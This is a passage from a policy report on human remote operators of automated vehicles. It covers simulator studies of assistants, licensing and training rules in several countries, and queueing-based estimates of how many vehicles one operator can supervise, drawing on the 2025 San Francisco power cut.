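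Remote assistants handled three routine requests in a simulation. In the first, a shuttle stopped at a puddle that reflected the surrounding buildings, and the assistant had to confirm that it could continue. In the second, a parked vehicle blocked the lane, and the assistant set waypoints around it. In the third, the road was closed, and the assistant chose one of several alternative routes.

When participants had no other work, they accepted a request after about seven seconds. They then took 33 seconds on average to clear the shuttle past the puddle, 46 to choose a route and 51 to set waypoints. In Mutzenich's experiment, where people only had to pick a direction, they took five or six seconds. Understanding the scene may therefore take up only a small part of the time. The rest is spent finding the right controls, entering the answer and checking it, which a better screen or more practice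 could speed up.

To imitate the pressure of other duties, the researchers had participants listen to a series of digits while they worked. In the easier version, participants said whether each digit matched the one before it. In the harder version, they compared each digit with the one two places back, so they had to remember more.

They took about seven seconds longer to resolve a request with the harder version than with the easier one. Their first response was no slower, probably because clicking "Accept" takes little thought. They rated their situation awareness at 7.6 when working without digits and 6.0 with the harder version, on a scale from −5 to 13, and their workload ratings rose from 6.6 to 10.3 out of 21.

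Surprisingly, participants were no slower with the easy digit task than with none. Practice is a likely reason. Everyone handled the requests first without digits and later with them, so getting used to the desk could have hidden some of the delay caused by the extra load. The true effect of distraction may be larger than the seven seconds measured.

Schrank and colleagues conclude that employers should be cautious about giving assistants further duties, and that separate staff could talk to passengers. The advice is sensible, although remembering digits is not much like calming a frightened passenger. The researchers measured how fast participants worked and how they felt, but not how often they made a wrong decision. Each request came with a suggested type of action, and participants had rehearsed all three beforehand, whereas an assistant who has to decide whether a school bus is loading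 children gets no such preparation.

The study shows that people with an engineering education could learn to handle routine requests within a single session of two and a half hours. It cannot show that this education makes a better assistant, because it had no comparison group without one. Bus drivers or dispatchers might have done just as well, and the researchers suggest testing a wider range of people.

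### Which listed skills have support

Taken together, the studies support the experts' lists unevenly. The strongest evidence concerns practice with the remote system, and it applies to remote drivers.

| Skill or qualification | Evidence from the tests |
|---|---|
| Specific training and practice | Good for remote driving: control improved over the first 600 km in Las Vegas. For assistance, there are only slight gains within a session |
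| Local knowledge | Some for remote driving, but the comparison mixes training with repetition and easier streets |
| Staying focused and handling a lot of information | The work clearly demands it. The studies did not test whether people with better attention perform better |
| Stress management and decisions under pressure | Remote drivers' own accounts |
| Knowledge of traffic rules | Indirect: people decided quickly in scenes that turned on signs and rules |
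| Driving licence | No test, because the studies of driving and assistance that report licences included only licence holders |
| Troubleshooting, dealing with passengers, situational empathy | None |

The tests also suggest that operators need two abilities missing from Razavi's list. They must be able to wait when a stopped vehicle needs no help, and to question a suggestion or a picture that may be wrong. Both are easy to test in a simulator, where a trainer could mix harmless stops, frozen video and bad proposals into the ordinary requests and count how often a recruit is fooled by them.

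None of these studies compared participants' measured driving skill with how well they assisted an automated vehicle, so whether one predicts the other is still an open question. The results give a few hints. Mutzenich recommends rehearsing the traffic rules during training, since people decided faster in scenes that depended on them, but someone could learn those rules without driving. In the DLR study, barely a third of the participants said they drove several times a week, and the group still coped with the routine requests.

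To settle the question, researchers would need to include people who have never driven, give everyone the same training and score answers for correctness as well as speed.

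## Licences, certificates and training

A call for certified remote operators could mean requiring a driving licence, a professional qualification, a course signed off by an employer, or a licence held by the operating company. These forms of certification give quite different assurances, and most countries combine several of them.

A driving licence shows that its holder once passed a test of traffic rules and vehicle control, but not how well they work at a remote operator's desk. It also gives the state some power over the holder, because the state can withdraw it.

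A professional qualification, such as an engineering degree, shows general knowledge. A mechanical engineer probably understands why a braking system reports a fault, but may never have seen the particular vehicle or its control software.

Employers and manufacturers can train remote operators on the actual screens, vehicles and streets they will work with. However, a company that decides whether its own recruits pass has a conflict of interest if it is short of staff. An outside examiner would reduce this conflict.

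Licensing the organisation lets an authority examine the whole operation, including the network, the shift pattern and the plan for responding to a crash, and close the service if it is unsafe. It doesn't show that the operator on duty is competent unless somebody also checks each operator.

Khastgir and Kim said in 2025 that there were no internationally agreed rules for training, licensing or assessing remote operators, according to Future Transport News. Their group at Warwick has made a licensing and qualification protocol one of its main research aims.

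### An engineer in charge in Germany

Germany has some of the most detailed personal requirements. They are in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the ordinance on driverless vehicles, which parliament last amended in May 2026. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must appoint a Technical Supervisor or qualify as one. The supervisor needs:

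- a degree or a state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical, aerospace or aircraft engineering
- a completed course on the vehicle from its manufacturer
- a driving licence for the vehicle's class
- a record that shows reliability, which the authority judges from a certificate of good conduct and two driver registers

More than three penalty points rule a candidate out.

The supervisor may delegate work to other people if the keeper agrees. These helpers need three years' experience in transport or the motor trade instead of an engineering qualification. The manufacturer must train them at least once a year, and each course ends with a practical test that includes simulated malfunctions. They need a driving licence for the vehicle's class only if they will drive the vehicle manually or approve manoeuvres.

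Suppose a control centre in Munich hires a bus driver with ten years' experience and a clean record. The driver cannot become the Technical Supervisor without an engineering qualification, but can work as a helper. Their bus licence allows them to release manoeuvres for an automated bus once they have passed the manufacturer's test. A colleague who has never held a driving licence could talk to passengers and send out recovery crews, if they have the required three years' experience.

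One of the supervisor's duties gives some reason to require an engineer, because it partly involves diagnosing technical faults. After a vehicle has put itself into a safe state, the supervisor must find out what triggered the stop and whether it was necessary before allowing the vehicle to continue, and must document the result. But the list of accepted subjects fits the job poorly, because it includes aerospace engineering but not computer science, although many stops probably originate in software.

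In its position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), Bitkom, an association of digital companies, argues that the degree requirement keeps capable people out without a measurable gain in safety. It also argues that a general degree is not sufficient proof that someone can work safely with a particular automated driving system (ADS). This second argument is true but weaker, because the ordinance also requires the manufacturer's course.

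Nobody has measured the gain from keeping or dropping the requirement for a technical education, and the German Aerospace Center's study had no comparison group without one. Bitkom's members would save money if the requirement were dropped, which is a reason to make such a comparison before changing the law. Bitkom also complains that the rules demand formal degrees for operational support work, but this overstates the problem because helpers do not need a degree.

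Bitkom's larger proposal is to let an organisation serve as the Technical Supervisor, with individuals carrying out different duties for it. Bitkom cites the British licence for operators of vehicles with no user in charge as a model. Under the present definition, the supervisor must be a natural person. This gives the authorities a specific person to question, but it is poorly suited to a fleet that runs day and night and divides the work between specialists. If Germany made the change, it would still have to decide what each specialist must know.

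### German rules for remote driving

A separate ordinance covers people who steer from a distance. The Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025) took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires at the end of November 2030. It comes from the same ministry, which had changed its name in the meantime. A remote driver must:

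- work for the vehicle's keeper under an employment contract
- be at least 21
- have held an EU, EEA or Swiss licence for the vehicle's class for three years without a break
- meet the standard of physical and mental fitness for drivers who carry passengers
- hear well enough, and be able to make out the relevant information on the screen
- have no more than three penalty points
- take the keeper's training course

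Schwindt and colleagues imagined teleoperators who serve several companies' fleets on demand. Under Germany's employment rule, they could not drive remotely for a company that does not employ them, so a shared centre would have to become the keeper of the vehicles or find some other arrangement.

The course must cover at least 11 topics. Several are not in any ordinary driving test: the causes of latency and how to compensate for it, faults in the video link, possible sickness from screens, and the effect of workload on safety. Others include taking and returning control, talking to passengers and police, and driving in different light, weather and traffic.

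The ordinance sets no minimum training hours, and its section on training mentions no examination. These requirements seem light compared with the hundreds of kilometres of practice that the remote drivers in Las Vegas needed.

After the course, the keeper must regularly assess whether each driver is still safe, by accompanying or recording journeys or by setting test drives in a simulator. It must retrain drivers when the technology or the operation changes, and it may not use anyone who fails to meet the requirements.

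The ordinance matches several recommendations of Maag and colleagues, but it leaves out the independent final examination they proposed. It also sets no time limit on permission to drive remotely. They recommended that permission expire after at most five years and be renewed only for people who still meet the fitness and character requirements.

The ordinance also requires only that a person has held a licence for three years, whereas the researchers asked for three years of active driving. Someone who passed at 18 and has hardly driven since would meet this requirement at 21.

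Under the two German ordinances, a helper who approves a manoeuvre for a driverless bus must pass a practical test every year, but oddly, a remote driver who steers a car through traffic has to attend a course and then satisfy their own employer.

The ordinance does not leave delay to training alone. If the delay in both directions adds up to more than 0.2 seconds, the system must calculate a lower speed limit, at which the vehicle travels no further during the longer delay than it would have done in 0.2 seconds:

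lower limit = current speed × 0.2 ÷ delay in seconds

At 50 km/h and a delay of 0.25 seconds, the limit falls to 40 km/h. With a delay of 0.38 seconds, the sum of Motional's two latencies, it would be about 26 km/h. The driver's screen must also show the stopping distance, including the distance added by the delay. A remote driver therefore needs to respond to a changing limit but not calculate it.

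The authority enforces the personal requirements for remote drivers through operating-area permits. To get a permit, the keeper must name each remote driver and prove that they are employed and trained. The authority must revoke the permit if the keeper uses someone who does not qualify. Because the keeper can lose its right to operate in the area over one unqualified driver, it has a strong reason to keep its records in order.

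The Bundesministerium für Verkehr's ordinance also requires each keeper to commission independent research into how remote driving affects traffic safety and the drivers, and whether the ordinance's requirements are appropriate. A final report is due 36 months after the vehicle's registration, so the first may not arrive until the end of 2028. The reports could show whether the training is adequate, but they will be less informative about the age limit or the three-year rule, because all the drivers studied will have met both.

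### Swiss training by level

Switzerland's ordinance on automated driving has been in force since 1 March 2025. Articles 34 to 43 set out the responsibilities, qualifications and technical conditions for driverless vehicles. An operator based in Switzerland must monitor the vehicles in real time. However, the country had no standard course that operators were legally required to take when Scherwey and Murri completed their federal study, according to Sauvain's interview with them.

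The two study leaders want to change that. They recommend mandatory certification for each of their five Remote Operation Levels, with regular refresher courses and recertification. Each programme would cover the same four subjects, adapted to the level:

- practice with simulated emergencies, such as a lost connection, a false obstacle or a vehicle that has left its operational design domain
- the vehicle, its sensors, the operator's interface and the technology that connects them
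- the law, particularly the articles on operators' duties and driving competence
- human factors, including stress and making decisions under uncertainty

The interview gives some idea of how the programmes would differ:

| Level | The operator's work | What the training would have to stress |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Monitoring several vehicles | Noticing which vehicle needs attention |
| 3 and 4 | Assisting one vehicle with a decision | Judging unclear traffic and choosing other routes |
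| 2 | Driving one vehicle remotely for a short time | Steering with a delay and handling difficult manoeuvres |

The study leaders explicitly call for targeted training in delay and complex manoeuvres at Level 2. The training emphasis for the other levels follows from the work they describe. Level 1, where a person controls the vehicle locally, would also need a programme, but the interview focuses on the other four levels.

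Dividing certificates by level makes sense for a large centre, where a recruit could start with monitoring and qualify for remote driving later. It is less practical for a small shuttle service with one person on the night shift. That person may have to monitor, assist and drive within the same ten minutes, so they would need all the certificates before their first shift alone.

Swiss operators could build on a training concept for remote operators from a project called Transport as a Service. Two pilot projects with automated delivery vehicles, Migronomous and Dynamic Micro-hub, held the first training sessions and put operators to work. The study gives no results for how well those operators performed, so the recommended syllabus is still expert opinion.

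### Great Britain licenses the organisation

British reform has focused on the company. In its advice paper *Remote Driving* (2023), the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, found no express rule that a driver must be inside the vehicle. But it found some rules hard to apply to anyone outside it. One requires the driver to have a full view of the road ahead. Another forbids leaving a vehicle without a licensed person in attendance unless the engine is off and the parking brake is on.

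This uncertainty could deter a careful company while doing little to stop a reckless one. It could also be unfair to staff, because the individual driver carries most of the legal accountability even when the organisation is at fault.

The commission's main remedy was a safety case, a document in which the organisation shows how its operation is safe enough. The case would cover ten matters, among them:

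- staff training
- staff health, fitness and vetting
- attention and rest periods
- what to do after an incident

The others include the network, cybersecurity, the workstation and the vehicle's response to a lost connection. Remote drivers would need a licence for every vehicle they control, specific training, health checks and regular breaks.

The Law Commission considered general conditions for all remotely driven vehicles, but rejected them because too little is known to write clear rules. In the short term, it preferred individual orders, which would let officials assess each fleet in its own setting. This approach is flexible, but it gives training providers no definite standard to teach.

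For the longer term, the commission proposed licensing organisations. A company that runs driverless vehicles would hold an operator's licence covering all its remote staff, while a company that only drives ordinary cars remotely would need a different licence. The commission wanted a single scheme to cover an organisation that uses both remote assistants and remote drivers, so that officials would not have to determine which role an operator was performing at each moment to know which rules applied.

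Developers told the commission that "well trained, well-supported and highly monitored professional drivers" would do better than today's motorists. Other respondents doubted that remote driving could ever be safe, especially in cars that cannot drive themselves. The commission concluded that there was no clear answer, which was fair because it had no comparison of crash rates.

Parliament adopted the operator's licence for driverless vehicles in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027. In the meantime, companies can apply for a permit to carry passengers. Popa (2026) reports in *Britain built a legal route to driverless taxis in May* that the permits became available on 15 May 2026 and that the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency runs the permit scheme.

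By early September, no company in London had completed the first stage of an application, so there was no example there yet of how strictly the authorities would examine a company's remote staff.

### California and Japan

California's 2018 rules for testing driverless cars treated remote operators much like drivers, requiring each to hold the proper class of licence for the test vehicle. The manufacturer had to run a training programme and certify that every operator had completed it, and the state relied on that certification. The state has since been working on a broader revision of these rules.

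A 2024 Californian law requires companies to keep a telephone line open for the emergency services and to give responders beside the vehicle a way to speak to a remote person. This affects who should be on shift, because a driving test does not prepare someone for such calls. Bitkom finds that Germany has no specific rules on how emergency crews should deal with the vehicle or its Technical Supervisor, and recommends the Californian arrangements as a model.

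Since April 2023, Japan's Road Traffic Act has required a company with a driverless service to obtain a permit and appoint a "specified automated operation supervisor", who works in the vehicle or at remote monitoring equipment. The supervisor does not need a driving licence, because the role does not include driving, but the company must train its staff for their duties.

The table below compares the requirements for each role. The British row gives the Law Commission's advice, and the Californian row gives the 2018 testing rules.

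| Place and role | Driving licence | Other qualification and training | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Technical Supervisor | For the vehicle's class | Engineering or technician's qualification; manufacturer's course | No rule in the section on supervisors |
| Germany, supervisor's helper | For the vehicle's class, if driving manually or releasing manoeuvres | Three years' relevant experience; yearly course with a practical test | No rule in the section on supervisors |
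| Germany, remote driver | For the vehicle's class, held for three years | Age 21; employer's course on 11 topics; regular checks | Germany |
| Switzerland, operator | The ordinance covers driving competence | No mandatory standard course at the time of the federal study | Switzerland |
| Great Britain, remote driver (advice) | For every vehicle driven | Specific training and health checks | Not abroad |
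| California, remote operator | Proper class for the test vehicle | Manufacturer's programme and certification | None in the 2018 definition |
| Japan, automated operation supervisor | Not required | Company's training | In the vehicle or at the monitoring equipment |

### Why location matters

Rules on where remote operators can work mainly help enforce the other rules. The Law Commission advised Britain to prohibit remote driving from abroad until it had suitable international agreements, because the authorities would struggle to enforce British law against a person or control centre in another country. If the operator is in the country where a crash happens, police can question them and a court can disqualify them from driving.

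Delay is a weaker reason because it hardly matters when the assistant's vehicle is stationary. National borders are also a crude measure of delay. Konstanz in Germany is much closer to Zurich than Geneva is, yet only an operator in Geneva could monitor a driverless vehicle in Zurich.

Waymo could not use its staff in the Philippines for remote driving in Germany or monitoring in Switzerland, the two European jobs with a location rule. It is less clear whether they could help a German Technical Supervisor. The German section on supervisors has no location rule, but the vehicle's keeper would have to satisfy the authority about every helper's record, and the manufacturer would have to retrain the helpers each year.

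### What companies require

American companies largely set their own standards for remote assistants. Waymo said in February 2026 that its assistants must hold a licence to drive a car or van. It also reviews their driving and criminal records and tests them for drugs.

Waymo's own certificates for particular types of request are closer to the actual work than a driving licence is. Someone licensed in the Philippines has learned Philippine traffic law but may not know when a driver in Texas has to stop for a school bus, so Waymo has to teach and test that itself. Outsiders cannot judge how demanding the certificates are without knowing the pass mark and how many recruits fail.

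A certificate shows only what an operator could do on the day of the test. May Mobility's checks before each shift can detect fatigue, and Tesla's audits can detect skills that have declined since the test.

### The state of international work

The United Nations regulation on automated driving systems, adopted in June 2026, is unlikely to settle what qualifications staff need. According to Future Transport News, which described the regulation before its adoption, the clauses on remote functions are technology-neutral and do not specify practices. Autohaus' *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos* summarises the new approval standard as at least as safe as a human. This requirement applies to the car and barely addresses who may work in the control centre.

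ISO, the international standards organisation, is starting with classification, and Khastgir said its standard would also cover performance requirements. This order is sensible because a certificate for "remote assistants" would mean little internationally while one country lets them draw a path and another lets them only approve one.

A common classification would also make certificates easier to transfer. An operator who moves from a German shuttle company to a Swiss one currently has to satisfy two sets of rules that divide the work differently. But even with an agreed list of roles, somebody would still have to decide how well a candidate must perform in each.

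### Does an assistant need a driving licence?

Nobody seriously disputes that a person who steers a car remotely should have a driving licence. Countries differ on whether an assistant who never steers needs one. France requires a licence, Japan does not, and Germany requires a supervisor's helpers to have one only for certain tasks.

The case for requiring a driving licence is that it is easy to check and that driving teaches people to judge traffic. A company can also ask for one before it has designed its own test.

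Opponents can reply that people can learn about traffic without getting a licence. Britain's theory test includes a hazard perception section, in which candidates watch video clips and click when they see a hazard developing. This is closer to an assistant's work than parallel parking is, and candidates take it before the practical test. An employer could require a similar test using footage from its own cameras.

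A clip may not be able to replace years on the road, as supporters of the licence would argue, but a licence doesn't guarantee those years, since many holders rarely drive. If experience is what matters, the rule should call for recent driving, as Maag and colleagues do for remote drivers. No experiment has yet compared assistants who drive with assistants who have never driven.

The main objection to the driving licence is that it tests the wrong skills. Candidates show that they can control one vehicle from inside it, with a direct view and immediate feedback. The test does not cover compressed video, delayed commands or several vehicles needing help at once, so someone can pass easily and still misread a junction on a flat screen.

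The licence requirement is usually defended as only a minimum. Germany also requires a manufacturer's course, and the Law Commission wanted remote drivers to have specific training as well as a licence. Extra training addresses the concern that licensed recruits will start unprepared, but it does not show that the licence adds anything once a recruit has passed a good course on traffic and the remote system.

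Requiring a driving licence adds a sanction, because an authority can take the licence away. In Germany, the authority can see from the registers when a supervisor has collected too many points. An employer's certificate has no such public record, so an operator whom one company dismisses for carelessness could apply to the next with a clean file. Even so, a speeding fine is an indirect sign of how someone will do remote work, such as answering questions about traffic cones. A register of remote operators' serious failures at work would be more relevant, but a country would first have to create it.

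A compulsory licence also excludes some people who might make good assistants. Someone whose epilepsy bars them from driving could not safely steer a moving car, but they might be able to assist vehicles that wait safely when nobody answers, provided a colleague can take over. A medical standard for drivers is therefore too strict for some assistants, and the Japanese rule avoids this problem.

Requiring a licence for the vehicle's class further reduces the number of people who qualify. A German helper who approves manoeuvres for an automated bus needs a bus licence, and much of the training for it covers handling a large vehicle from the driver's seat. Some of that knowledge is useful, such as how far the rear swings out in a tight turn. But when the bus plans the turn and the helper only approves it, a short lesson would probably be enough.

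An operator who never steers can also count as a driver. The Law Commission counts anyone who brakes, or who watches the road in order to make an immediate safety-critical intervention, as a driver. An operator who presses a stop button is driving if the vehicle brakes in its lane, but only assisting if it finds a safe place and pulls over by itself. Operators at different companies could therefore press identical buttons but have different licence requirements, because only the one who is driving would need a licence.

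Germany's task-based rule for helpers comes closest to a sensible answer. It requires a licence where the helper's judgement can send a vehicle into traffic, and exempts those who talk to passengers or arrange repairs. A regulator could refine it by accepting a demanding test of traffic law and interpreting remote scenes in place of the licence, at least for assistants whose vehicles stand still until the assistant answers. Anyone who has to watch a moving vehicle and brake it in an emergency should both hold a licence and pass the test.

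## How many vehicles one person can look after

Replacing drivers with remote operators saves labour only if each operator serves several vehicles. The supervision ratio is the number of vehicles per operator on duty, so 1:30 means one operator for 30 vehicles. It depends on how often the vehicles ask for help, how long each request takes, how long a vehicle may wait for an answer, and whether someone has to watch the vehicles between requests.

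A remote driver can look after only one vehicle at a time. Grabbe, Brettschneider and Bengler (2024), in *The work organization in teleoperated driving*, assume a 1:1 ratio for remote driving but consider the ratio for other remote work an open question. Any saving in staff has to come from the hours when a vehicle needs no driver. In *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023), 125 remote drivers did the work of 250 truck drivers because they could switch to another truck when one stood idle between trips. If all the trucks had to leave at eight in the morning, the company would still need 250 drivers.

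Continuous monitoring limits the ratio too, because nobody can watch 30 streets at once. Most of the American companies therefore rely on the vehicle to request help. The safety engineer Philip Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, points out that this works only if the vehicle can detect when it needs help. A robotaxi from Cruise, General Motors' former driverless taxi company, once trapped a pedestrian underneath it and incorrectly identified what had happened. It sent a crash alert to the control centre but began to pull over without waiting for a reply, dragging the pedestrian.

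That is a serious objection to relying on requests, but a person watching 30 screens would probably not have stopped the car in time either.

### The queue for one operator

Suppose one operator serves 30 vehicles that each need help once an hour on average. Requests arrive at random, and handling times are exponentially distributed with a mean of one minute, so most requests are quick and a few take much longer. A one-minute mean is reasonable because routine requests took about 40 to 60 seconds in the German Aerospace Center's simulator.

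Although the operator has only 30 minutes of work an hour, half of the requests arrive while the operator is busy with another one. The average wait is one minute across all requests and two minutes for those that have to wait. If each request took two minutes instead of one, the operator would have 60 minutes of work an hour. The operator would then have no spare time to make up for chance delays, and the queue would grow without limit.

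Ten operators could instead share 300 vehicles, with whoever is free taking the next request. Each operator would have as much work as with their own 30 vehicles, but only about 3.6% of requests would wait, and the average wait over all requests would fall to 0.4 seconds. Waits would be rarer because a request would wait only if all ten operators were busy, whereas before it could wait for one busy operator while a colleague was idle.

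These figures come from the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan their staffing. The load, *a*, is the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each one takes. For *m* operators:

B = (aᵐ ÷ m!) × m ÷ (m − a)

share of requests that wait = B ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵐ⁻¹/(m−1)! + B)

average wait = share that wait × minutes per request ÷ (m − a)

For the single operator, *a* is 0.5 and *m* is 1, so B is 1 and the share that wait is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or half. For the pool, *a* is 5 and *m* is 10. The formula works only if *a* is smaller than *m*, because otherwise the team cannot keep up.

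A company can use pooling to shorten the wait or to employ fewer people:

| Operators | Vehicles | Ratio | Requests that wait | Average wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1:30 | 50% | 60 seconds |
| 10 | 300 | 1:30 | 3.6% | 0.4 seconds |
| 7 | 300 | 1:43 | 32% | 10 seconds |
| 6 | 300 | 1:50 | 59% | 35 seconds |

Six operators in a pool give a shorter average wait than ten who each look after their own 30 vehicles. But the pooled operators are busy for 50 minutes of every hour, which leaves little time for breaks, passengers or unexpectedly difficult requests.

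A 35-second wait hardly matters when the vehicle is standing in a car park, but it matters a great deal on a level crossing. An average also doesn't show the longest waits, so a company needs to know how many requests go unanswered for longer than the vehicle can safely wait.

### When the requests arrive together

The calculation assumes that one vehicle's request does not make another's more likely. If a citywide event made the 300 vehicles send requests ten times as often, 50 requests would arrive every minute. The ten operators can handle only ten a minute, so the backlog would grow by 40 a minute. Pooling would no longer help, because no operator would be idle. The centre would need more than 50 operators to keep up.

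The backlog cannot grow at that rate for long, because a vehicle that has stopped to wait sends no new requests. In a fleet of 300, it would level off with about 240 vehicles stopped and 60 moving, and each request would take around 24 minutes from start to finish. If the surge ended after ten minutes, the team would still need almost half an hour to clear the queue.

Even the usual number of requests can cause long waits if they come in groups. Suppose the fleet still sends 300 requests an hour, but 50 arrive together every ten minutes. The operators' total workload is the same, but four-fifths of the requests now have to wait, and the average wait rises from 0.4 seconds to more than a minute and a half.

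In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) developed a way to calculate staffing for teams of remote operators using a system called look-ahead assistance. When a vehicle approaches an uncertain situation, it sends its current state to the control centre, where software simulates several ways the scene could develop. Different people choose what the vehicle should do in each simulation before it gets there, and several people may answer the same one to guard against mistakes. One vehicle's request can therefore create work for many people at once.

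Daw and colleagues treat unfinished work like the water level in a reservoir, which jumps when a group of tasks arrives and falls as people complete them. The centre needs enough staff that the work is unlikely to exceed its capacity. They found that remote support would be much more efficient than putting a safety driver in every car, even with vehicles performing as they did at the time. They also note that disasters produce large groups of tasks, which could involve most of a city's fleet.

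### Goodall's estimate for the United States

Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, used the Erlang C formula to estimate how many remote operators the United States would need if every vehicle drove itself. The best-known estimate, 19,072, is now mainly of historical interest because it is based on a request rate from test drives in 2018.

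That year, Waymo's test cars in California drove 17,847 km on average between disengagements, in which the software or the test driver ended automated driving. At 45 km/h, the average American driving speed, that is one disengagement every 397 hours. Goodall treated each disengagement as a support request and assumed that it took five minutes to resolve. There would be 25.3 million vehicles on the road in the busiest hour of the day shift and 17.7 million in the busiest hour of the night shift. Goodall then doubled the number of staff to allow for days off.

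The calculation also needs a limit on waiting. Call centres typically aim to answer 80% of calls within 20 seconds, which Goodall considered too lenient for a vehicle that might be in danger. Instead, the chance that a vehicle needs help when no operator is free should be no higher than the chance that a human driver suddenly becomes incapacitated. Goodall used airline pilots' medical records to estimate the risk of incapacitation at 2.32 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. At one request every 397 hours, this limit allows only about one request in 11,000 to wait.

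Meeting this strict limit takes surprisingly few extra operators. The average workload alone would require about 18,000 people, so only about 1,000 of the 19,072 are needed to keep waiting rare. Independent requests even out almost perfectly in such a large pool, and each operator on duty could cover more than 4,000 moving vehicles.

The request rate is the weak point of this estimate. Goodall acknowledges that test drivers initiated some of the disengagements themselves, and that future vehicles might request help more often than the reports indicate. If each vehicle requested help once an hour instead of once every 397 hours, the same method would give an estimate of about 7.2 million operators.

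The assumption that requests are independent is just as important. Goodall tested an emergency by adding a million vehicles to the roads in the busiest hour of the night shift, and found that 57% of requests would wait, for an average of eight seconds. But the test kept the usual rate of requests per vehicle, which a real disaster could also change.

Goodall (2024) returned to the problem in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, which considers what would happen if the authorities stopped automated vehicles across a whole city. About 147,000 vehicles in Boston might need a remote driver at once, far more than the 19,072 operators in the country, of whom only roughly 5,600 would be working during the day. At five minutes per vehicle, those on duty would need more than two hours to deal with Boston's vehicles, even if they handled no others.

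### The San Francisco power cut

A milder version of this happened on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a "concentrated spike" in these requests. The spike created a backlog, and delayed answers added to the congestion in some places.

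Waymo's account confirms that support requests are not always independent, since one event led many cars to send the same request within a few hours. The account does not give the number of requests or the length of the delays, so it does not show how far the surge exceeded the staff's capacity.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing with the state regulator, cites figures disclosed by Waymo on the effect on the streets. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on without anyone fetching it. Some of the cars may have been stuck in ordinary traffic, so the 1,593 stops are not a count of unanswered requests.

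Emergency services had to wait as well. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo told a hearing that the surge in assistance requests had also slowed its answers on the hotline. This suggests that some of the same people handled both the requests and the hotline.

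If Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty that evening, the number it reported two months later, there were at most 12 cars in the affected area per assistant, which is a generous ratio. At 30 seconds per answer, the team could have handled one request from every car in about six minutes. The long delays therefore probably came from cars sending new requests at one dark junction after another, cases that took much longer than usual, or assistants being busy with other cities.

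Traffic jams make requests harder to resolve. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to move certain cars before the rest. The Erlang C formula assumes that an operator can complete each request independently, but in a jam the third car in line can't act on an operator's answer until the first one moves. Handling times can therefore rise at the same time as the number of requests.

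Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. He has a point, because the cars could cross dark junctions and Waymo could have taken them off the road sooner. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m., and the city received the most incident reports between 6 and 8 p.m., as one would expect when a backlog already exists. But the rule about asking for confirmation was part of the cars' design.

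Waymo is changing that rule, having introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. It now gives the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This is cheaper than employing enough people for a rare surge, because most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. But it means fewer people check the cars' decisions on the nights when junctions are most confusing.

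### When the operator can fail too

Queueing calculations assume that every answer is correct. Grabbe and colleagues include human error by treating the vehicle and its operator as a chain that works only if both of them do. Their measure is the mean time between failures. If V is the vehicle's mean time between failures, H the operator's, and R the time it takes to resolve a vehicle's failure, then:

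time between failures of the whole system = 1 ÷ (1/V + 1/H + R/(V × H))

In their example, the vehicle fails every 20 minutes, the operator fails every 60 minutes and each vehicle failure takes five minutes to resolve. Together, the vehicle and the operator fail every 1 ÷ (0.050 + 0.017 + 0.004) minutes, or about every 14 minutes, which is more often than the vehicle alone.

The figures are illustrative. The 60 minutes is based on an operator who gets 30% of interventions wrong, the top of the range that Grabbe and colleagues take from a standard work on human reliability. At the bottom of the range, 1%, the operator would fail about once every 2,000 minutes, and the system would last almost 20 minutes. It could not last longer than 20 minutes because the vehicle fails that often. If the vehicle failed only every 200 minutes, the system would last about 45 minutes even with the 30% error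 rate. Grabbe and colleagues therefore consider it crucial that the vehicle is reliable and that the conditions in which it drives are chosen carefully.

Cutting the repair time from five minutes to one raises this measure only from 14.1 to 14.8 minutes. But it makes a big difference to passengers, because the vehicle is out of action for one minute in every 21 instead of five in every 25. Repair time also affects how many vehicles one operator can supervise. With five-minute repairs, each vehicle occupies the operator for a fifth of the time, so five vehicles would leave no time to spare.

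The formula suits a service in which a person must monitor the vehicle all the time. It fits Waymo less well, because Waymo's cars keep driving when no assistant is connected and can reject an assistant's advice. In that kind of service, an operator's mistake matters only when a car has requested help and follows the advice.

In a paper published a year before the power cut, Grabbe and colleagues also warned that vehicles' faults may not be independent, for example in convoys or widespread bad weather.

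### Ratios in service

The clearest current figure comes from Waymo, which had about 70 assistants on duty and 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or about one assistant for every 43 vehicles. Waymo gave both numbers in its reply to Senator Markey but withheld its operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential. Its fleet has since grown to roughly 4,000, so the ratio may have changed.

Only some of the 3,000 cars were on the road at once. The fleet drove a little over four million miles a week. If the cars averaged 15 to 20 mph, about 1,200 to 1,600 were moving at any moment, or 17 to 23 for each assistant. This ratio measures the workload better than 1:43, because parked cars presumably need little help.

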